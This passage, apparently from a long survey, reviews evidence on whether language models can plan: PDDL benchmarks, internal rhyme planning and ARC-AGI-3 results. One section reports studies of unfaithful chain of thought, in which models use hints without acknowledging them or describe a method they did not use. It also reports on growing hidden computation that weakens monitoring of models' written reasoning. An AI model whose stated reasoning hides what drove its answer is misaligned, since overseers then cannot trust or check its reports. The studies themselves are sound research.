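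Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the two PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners: the common baseline LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers then tested the models again after replacing every name with a random string, which does not affect a classical planner.

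The table gives the number of tasks solved, out of 45 in each domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches around allergies) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
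| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a maze) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **152** | **231** |

GPT-5 roughly matched LAMA, which solved 204 tasks. The older GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones. Many of the valid plans were long. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps for a lift task.

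Gemini solved 11 more tasks than the best classical planner, but this lead is too small to rank them because each task was attempted only once. The lead also comes almost entirely from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. Gemini did clearly worse on Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, and choosing the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The study does show that a general-purpose model can now compete with specialised search programs on large, newly generated problems.

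The runs with random names are the better evidence on retrieval, but the new names did not always hide the domain. Gemini exposes some of its reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out the original domain, for instance by inferring Sokoban from a grid with things to push. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so memories of similar tasks may have helped it on those four. Its score on them fell from 104 to 97, while its score on the other four, which it never identified, fell only from 141 to 134. If its performance had depended mainly on recognising the domain, the score on the unrecognised domains should have fallen far more.

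GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the tasks were disguised, and DeepSeek-R1 solved about 40% fewer. Kambhampati's retrieval account therefore fits some models much better than others, describing GPT-4 well but Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly.

A language model is still not a sensible replacement for a classical planner when the problem is already written in PDDL. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, and the language models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. VAL can reject a faulty plan, but nothing guarantees that a language model will find a plan when one exists.

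La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had models translate problems into PDDL, correct the files using error messages and pass them to a classical planner. This raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% unaided and did not improve. The wide gap between these two recent models' unaided scores may come partly from their settings, such as how much reasoning each does by default. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and the score it gave the same set of GPT-5.4's unaided plans varied by 6 percentage points, so small differences in these figures mean little.

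### Shortest plans, and why search can lose

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They expected classical planners to keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, which is much harder in general. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found an exception in Blocksworld, reported in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). They asked Gemini 3 Pro to plan how to dig target blocks out of tall towers and stack them in a set order. It produced shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. From about 25 target blocks, LAMA either failed or gave plans that were increasingly longer than necessary. A planner that guarantees shortest plans finished none of the problems within its 60-second limit.

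The smallest problem in one of the test sets shows what the model had to do. It has 50 blocks, and the prompt lists which block is on which in scrambled order. The goal is to put b3 on b16. The model has to trace from the scattered facts that seven blocks lie above b3 and three above b16. Moving a block to the table takes two actions, so the shortest plan has

2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions

where the last two pick up b3 and stack it. Gemini's published reasoning summary follows this route. It lists the blocks above each target, then clears them one by one. Across the tests, successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, which also suggests that the model was working through the moves in order. (Whether the written steps produce the answer is the subject of the next section.)

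The comparison favors the model, though. The researchers put at most one target block in each tower, so that a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan. A few lines of code written for these problems would solve all of them. General planners fail because they search the combined possibilities of all the towers, whereas Gemini treated each tower separately. Recognizing that a problem can be divided this way is a real planning skill, but a different one from searching a large space well.

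The paper's figures are also less impressive than the "near-perfect precision" described in its summary. Gemini solved about 58% of the problems with growing numbers of target blocks and, according to a later passage, found a shortest plan for only 21%. When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, so that the order of work mattered more, Gemini still solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for just 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

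### *The Illusion of Thinking*, retested

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the most widely discussed case against reasoning models. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase: the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and Blocksworld. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and accuracy fell to zero for both beyond a certain size. As puzzles approached that size, reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning.

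A reply by Lawsen criticized the scoring. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. A model that has to list every move reaches its output limit on the larger puzzles whether or not it understands the method, and models asked instead for a program that prints the moves did well. The Apple test also marked models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, since six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three.

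Both objections are valid, but neither explains every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing puzzle that takes only 11, so solution length alone doesn't account for its failures.

Later tests support the finding that success declines as problems grow, but they don't support a fixed limit. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73% of a range of Tower of Hanoi puzzles without tools. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro went from producing the shortest plans to failing as problems grew, much like the collapse Apple reported. But this happened at a far larger problem size, and after a wide range of sizes where the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

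The finding that models write less on harder problems has held up least well. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B kept writing more reasoning as problems got harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more when Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names, and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

### What still makes a problem hard

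Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to keep walking in the same direction. Even so, the three models they tested became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves. Most errors were miscounts of the corridor's length, and some models repeated the same step until they ran out of tokens.

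Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only a little. The planner solved whatever problem the model described, but the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. The model did worse on vertical corridors, which appear in the prompt as a long run of line breaks. A better search method cannot fix this failure to read the map. The failure is also less general than it first seemed. On corridors of length 90 to 100, La Malfa and colleagues report success rates of 34% for GPT-5 and 76–78% for two of Google's small Gemini Flash models. Connecting the Gemini models to a classical planner lowered their success rates, in one case from 78% to 20%.

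Changing the names in a planning problem can affect performance even when the structure stays the same, at least for older models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones, leaving the structure and shortest plans unchanged. Success for Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40% with all of them replaced. The sample is small, but the direction agrees with the larger studies. Unfamiliar names would slow people down too, so some loss doesn't prove that a model relies on retrieval. The size of the loss is better evidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 6%.

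Models can also do worse when they act one step at a time. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 tasks in two forms. In one, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it worked as an agent that could inspect the current state before each action, and an impossible action ended the attempt. The best result on solvable tasks was 78% for complete plans and 40% for agents, even though the second form should be no harder, since an agent can write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The agents inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, although the instructions advised checking when unsure.

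The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, which are all old and not reasoning models. It also ended each attempt at the first impossible action, whereas most real harnesses return an error and let the agent continue. The study is therefore weak evidence about current agents, but it is a good demonstration that a model that can plan may still not do so when its harness prompts it for one action at a time.

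Those models were worst at recognising impossible tasks, which they did in only 32 of 360 attempts. In the form that asked for a complete plan, 13 of the 22 correct answers came from a single task, in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball. The models called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

### One ability or two

Recognizing that a goal is out of reach may require a separate ability from following rules over hundreds of steps. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this using 1,040 questions of eight types about planning problems. Some types concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Others concern the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could bring about a certain fact, or which facts, called landmarks, must become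 true at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block problem, "A is clear" is a landmark because the hand cannot move A until C has been removed.

The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing, which infers hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is a product of two terms:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

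The model has abilities θ₁ and θ₂, and the question's demands on them are b₁ and b₂. The chance of success is the product of two terms, one for each ability, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of success is 27%. Raising the first term to 0.99 increases that to only about 30%, while raising the second to 0.9 increases it to 81%.

The first ability mattered mainly for questions about single steps, and it improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second mattered for questions about what is reachable and which facts are landmarks, and it hardly improved. Prompts that asked the model to think about landmarks and reachability helped some models and hurt others. A harness that let models keep files of explored states and dead ends did no better overall than plain chain of thought for seven of the eight models that could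 use it.

The statistical evidence for two abilities is modest. On held-out questions, the two-ability version predicted 86.1% of the results correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single-ability version. Stronger evidence is that the two groups of questions responded very differently to extra size and reasoning. All the models were small, with at most 27 billion weights, so the second ability may appear only in larger ones.

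Corrêa and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their score counts only the valid plans a model finds. A model can solve hundreds of ordinary tasks without having to recognise that a goal is impossible. None of these studies covers the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5 models. Repeating the 2024 test with impossible Blocksworld goals on one of them would take little work, and it would reveal more about whether models can recognise such goals than another high score on solvable problems.

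## Whether written reasoning or hidden computation does the planning

Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning summary for the buried blocks reads as if the model planned in the text, but the text could relate to the plan in three ways. The model may need the written steps to reach the answer. It may instead work out the plan internally, during the computation that produces each token, and write it down afterwards. Or the steps may resemble reasoning but have little to do with how the model got its answer. More than one of these can be true of the same answer, since a model might choose an approach internally and still need the text to carry it out.

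To tell them apart, researchers have taken the text away, looked inside the network, and altered the text to see whether the result changed.

### Why writing steps down should help

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what the layers below it worked out, including their results for earlier tokens, but nothing flows back down the stack. In a network with D layers, the longest chain of calculations that depend on one another is therefore D layers long, however hard the question. Writing a token gets round this limit, because the model reads its own output in at the bottom of the stack and starts again. After t written tokens, the chain can be as long as

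D × (t + 1)

With 100 layers, an immediate answer allows 100 layers of dependent calculation. An answer that follows 1,000 tokens of reasoning allows about 100,000.

For some problems, the length of this chain matters more than the total computation. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the prompt lists a long series of swaps. Where the ball goes at each swap depends on where it was before. Someone who writes down the ball's position after every swap can take one easy step at a time, whereas a network that answers at once has to combine the whole series within its D layers. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no fixed number of layers can do this for series of every length.

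In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how what a transformer can compute grows with the number of steps it writes. They asked what a transformer with the best possible weights could compute from a prompt of n tokens as n increases.

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Problems that a fixed number of rounds of parallel calculation can solve | Cannot follow the ball through a series of any length |
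| About log n (10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more, at most | Still cannot always tell whether a route connects two places on a map of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do | Can follow the ball |
| About n² | More again | Can tell whether the route exists |
| Any polynomial number, such as n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

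The limits in the first two rows depend on standard but unproved conjectures. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues, who showed that a chain of thought lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problem grew.

The one-way-street problem is a simple planning problem in which each junction is a state, each street is an action, and a route is a plan. Transformers that answer at once therefore cannot, in general, tell whether a plan exists on a large enough map, while transformers that write enough steps can. But this assumes that the prompt contains the whole map. A PDDL file is far smaller than the map it describes, and a problem with only ten blocks has millions of states. Even n³ written steps would not be enough to visit every state of a large problem, so a model that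 writes at length still needs good shortcuts to find a plan.

These theorems describe what transformers can do with the best possible weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a slightly idealised transformer. The limits apply only as prompts grow indefinitely, so they do not rule out that a large network could solve a particular problem with three blocks, or thirty, before writing anything. Experiments are needed to show how much current models can do this way.

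### What models can do without writing

*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) measures how well models solve problems without written reasoning. It uses about 30 sets of short-answer tasks, including arithmetic, competition mathematics, chess puzzles and sudoku, with estimates of how long each task takes a person. The model must answer immediately, in a single token. Gould and colleagues then fit a curve to find the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every year. The three-minute estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour.

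A person can solve a small block puzzle in three minutes, but human time measures difficulty for people, and a network may simply recall something that a person spends three minutes on. The three-minute average also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, has a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take a person about 15 minutes. It has the same chance on Tower of London puzzles that take a person only about 20 seconds. Psychologists use these puzzles, which involve rearranging coloured balls on pegs, to test planning. Hidden computation seems to handle much shorter tasks in planning than in mathematics, at least on this one puzzle.

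Even so, Astra's results in mathematics are a big jump. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that in one AISI test Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. If that time doubled once a year, the increase would have taken nearly three years.

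The network's design may be part of the reason. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) refers to reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. With r passes through D layers, the chain of dependent calculations for one token grows from D layers to r × D. This raises the limit on how many dependent calculations the model can do for an immediate answer, but doesn't remove it unless r can grow with the problem.

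Better prediction also seems to help. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is another way to express the pretraining loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss)

In the example about "So long and thanks for", the average loss of 0.54 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.72, where perfect prediction would give 1. Models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which suggests that predicting text is related to working things out. This doesn't mean that they plan, because a model could answer a hard mathematics question by combining many facts at once without choosing a sequence of actions.

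### A rhyme chosen in advance

Writing the second line of a rhyming couplet is a small planning problem, because the line has to make sense and end on the right sound. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. A model can improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme when it gets to the end, or it can plan, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads to it. Both methods could produce the same line, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one the model used.

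*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the hidden computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The researchers trained a stand-in for part of the network. Its activity breaks down into 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a place. They traced which features influenced which, then checked their account by turning features up or down in the original model. In one case, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A group of features for Texas linked Dallas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had identified the state and then its capital without writing out the first step.

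Researchers gave Claude the first line of a poem, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the next line. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed too, since "like a" does not suit "habit". In a related test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

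Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Claude did not plan or their tools missed the plan. When they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about a moonlit night ended with a lone white rabbit. The experiment shows that a model trained on next-token prediction can choose a word in advance and write towards it. It is poor evidence of how often models do so, because the researchers chose to present successes and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

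### Later tests on open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, repeated the idea with a much simpler method on 23 open models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They recorded the network's activity at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and took the difference:

s = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

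They then added s to the network's activity at a single token at the end of the first line. Without s, one of Google's Gemma models followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When s pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed successfully without s.

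Maar and colleagues tested whether the words in the middle of a line lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word, then asked each model to finish what was left. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and got a less impressive result. They point out that researchers can sometimes read a future word from a network's activity even when the network isn't planning. For example, if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its future outputs are predictable without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly counts a place in the network as active in planning only if copying in activity from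 a poem with a different rhyme redirects the output.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test has the model complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", the model must already be planning to write "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined this way, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the features for the planned word made it choose "an" less often. Smaller models sometimes failed to match an earlier word to a later one they could predict. In a similar test, they correctly worked out how many dogs were left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

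The larger models showed the same weakness in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planned rhyme, these models produced the new one about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of around 60%. But the rewritten line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did, so although the models had selected the ending sound, they seldom built the line around it.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues ask whether the earlier words in a line help set up its rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether changing the plan produces a line that fits the new plan better, which is closer to what planning normally means. Their results also improved with model size, and they suggest that looking ahead develops late because pretraining never makes a network continue from its own bad choices. Reinforcement learning does make it continue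 from its own words, which should put more pressure on it to plan ahead. If so, the heavily trained reasoning models of 2026 may look further ahead than Claude 3.5 Haiku or a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

Even a perfect result on couplets would show planning over only ten words or so. The model chooses an ending and finds words that reach it, which fits the definition of a plan quite well. But it doesn't have to predict how a program will behave after an edit, or keep track of blocks that get in one another's way. The experiments show that a next-token predictor can consider more than the next token, but they provide little evidence of how far internal planning extends in longer tasks.

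### Reasoning that leaves things out

If a network can select an ending before it writes, it might also select an answer before it writes a chain of thought, then write reasoning that leads to that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch between how Claude added 36 and 59 and how it explained the addition. Inside the network, one path estimated a total near 92 while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation came after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought, but it shows that a model can learn to describe one method from its training text while using another.

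Researchers usually test chains of thought by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint must have influenced it, and an honest account would mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often wrote a justification for the suggested answer instead, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models also use hints without mentioning them. Maar and colleagues point out that to write a justification for C, the model must have had C as its target before it started. The hint results therefore make the written reasoning less trustworthy, but they are also evidence that the network looks ahead.

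How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a model has to argue against a bad hint but can follow a good one without comment. With rates this far apart, a single honesty rate for a model would mean little.

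The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might say that one river is longer than another, then say the opposite when the question names them in reverse order, and give plausible reasons both times. Those reasons cannot have decided both answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful.

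Studies like these mostly show that a chain of thought can leave out an influence on the answer, not that the written steps had no effect on it. Many of the questions are also ones that a model could answer without any steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier tests in which Lanham and colleagues cut a chain of thought short or put errors into it, and models could still reach the right answer. That is unsurprising for an easy question, since someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 will give the right answer even with a mistake in the working. A fairer test of the written steps needs a problem too long for the network to solve without them.

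### Mazes and corrupted traces

Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of the steps matters, by training models on the records of a search program. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the problems include mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, and the program is A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

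f = g + h

where g is the number of moves made so far and h is an estimate of the number still needed. In one maze, the start is at (2,10) and the goal at (8,3). If h ignores walls and counts squares across and up, it begins at 6 + 7 = 13. A move to (3,10) gives f = 1 + 12 = 13, and a move in the wrong direction to (1,10) gives f = 1 + 14 = 15, so A* tries (3,10) first. The record of these choices is called a trace.

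Some models learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others also learned to write a trace of an A* search before each solution. Because the traces follow a strict format, a program can check whether a model's trace is a valid A* search, separately from whether its path works. Nobody can check the loose English of an ordinary reasoning model this way.

*Position* (2025), a paper by the same group, reports that a model trained only on correct traces can still write invalid ones. The group also found that training on corrupted traces, whose steps did not fit the maze, still helped. *Position* suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than what the steps mean. It adds that reinforcement learning is unlikely to make the steps more valid, because most such training rewards only the final answer.

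This is good evidence that a model can write text that looks like a search without using that search to find the path. The models learned only one narrow kind of puzzle, though, and may have learned to find paths without using the trace. Additional tokens can also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. For example, GPT-6 Astra does better on competition mathematics when the numbers from 1 to 500 follow the question. The network can do additional calculations in parallel at those positions. Unlike written steps, however, the numbers don't make a longer chain of calculation possible, because they can't pass an intermediate result back to the network's first layer.

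### Why long plans still need the text

The best reply to sceptics about written reasoning is that long computations are hard to do without it. Reasoning models have written valid plans of more than a thousand steps, and current agents finish jobs that take people many hours. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 is limited to tasks that take people three minutes, which is far too short for such work. Removing the written reasoning should make little difference if it were only for show.

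The length of a chain of thought is weaker evidence that written reasoning does the planning than a model's loss of ability without that reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more reasoning for longer block plans, but *Position* uses a grid with no walls to argue that a trace's length can have little to do with how hard the problem is.

A model can need written reasoning to complete a task and still leave some of its reasoning out of the text. For example, a model that could not keep track of 200 blocks without writing down their positions might still choose which tower to clear first for reasons it never writes. In long tasks, it seems most likely that hidden computation picks the next few steps, and sometimes where they should end, while the text carries results between steps too far apart for one pass through the network to connect. This fits both the theory and the rhyming experiments. In the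 login repair, a model could easily have noticed the mix-up between seconds and milliseconds before writing anything, but it could not have traced the same fault through hundreds of files without writing.

The amount of reasoning that models need to write out is changing quickly. AISI's figure for mathematics without written working rose more than sixfold with a single model. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It expects both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. If so, the written plan will be weaker evidence of how a model chose what to do on tasks short enough to work out inside the network.

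## Whether agents can work out an unfamiliar environment

The PDDL tests gave the full rules and goal for every planning problem, but agents at work often get neither. For example, an agent that takes over an undocumented booking system has to learn what the buttons do, partly by pressing them, and may have to guess which results the owner wants. A model that only adapts plans from its training text should do badly here, because no text describes the rules. To do well, an agent must predict the results of its actions from what it has seen so far, which LeCun and Sutton doubt language models can do.

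The best-known test of whether agents can work out an unfamiliar environment is ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the foundation to measure how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills.

### A game without instructions

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and the prompt for models contains little more than the instruction to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned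 in earlier ones.

In a public game known as Locksmith, or ls20, the grid is a map seen from above, with a small block among walls, a bordered square with a pattern inside, and another pattern in the bottom left corner. A newcomer presses a key and the block moves up. Other keys move it in other directions, and pressing towards a wall does nothing. A bar gets shorter with each move, so moves are probably limited. The bordered square stands out, but the block can't enter it. Then the block crosses an odd-looking tile and the pattern in the corner changes.

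This suggests that the corner pattern may be a key, that the tile may change its shape, and that the bordered square may be a lock that opens when the patterns match. The player can test this theory by stepping off the tile and back on until the patterns match, then walking to the lock. If the level ends, the player has confirmed both the rule and the goal. Later levels add complications such as a tile that changes the key's colour. Random key presses would win the first level about once in 355 tries, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

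### Counting moves

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent took (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median for people who finished the level when playing the game for the first time. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so that the score for a game with n levels is

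E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

with zero for levels the agent never finished. The score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first of six levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/21, or about 11%, despite having finished half the levels.

Scoring agents on the number of actions they take stops them from winning by trying everything. A 2025 preview of the test ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. Dries Smit of the Swiss company Tufa Labs won the preview with a brute-force search over actions that changed the image on screen. In an interview with Tim Scarfe,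 Smit described how the method did much worse once the organisers scored efficiency.

Only moves in the game count, so an agent can think for an hour or run a thousand simulations between two key presses without lowering its score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, not 100%. The baseline leaves out people who failed to finish a level, and squaring the ratio heavily penalises players who use more moves.

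### From 0.51% to 100% in eight months

The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The table shows ARC Prize's scores for commercial models. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

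| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| By August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported the first two scores in a July post, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and Faisal (2026) gives the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra had already reached 100% in November, the first model to do so, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

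In the spring, models failed in ways that fitted Kambhampati's retrieval account quite well. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. ARC Prize found three recurring errors. The models noticed the local effect of an action but failed to fit it into a general rule. They mistook a game for a familiar one. They sometimes finished an early level without learning anything they could use on the next.

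By September this account no longer fitted the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The test games were private, so the model could not have retrieved their solutions, but it could have retrieved ways of playing if OpenAI had trained it on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a real danger that probably affected the foundation's two earlier tests. In one run, Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours in those tests, although the prompt never mentioned it. Even a model with such practice would still have to discover each new game's rules and goal.

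Much smaller systems have also done well. Entries in the foundation's competition must run without internet access, on one graphics processor, within nine hours. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize, for work up to the end of June, with "The Duck", which ARC Prize describes as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs also won the final with 72.56%, according to Faisal, although the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. It used an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit the hardware and run inside Codex.

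### What a model forgets between moves

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same games differ by 37 percentage points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a July investigation into why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly, had already identified most of the cause.

They found two problems with the standard harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at roughly one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 grids. After 42 moves in Locksmith, a player with this handicap might forget what the odd tile did and have to discover it again.

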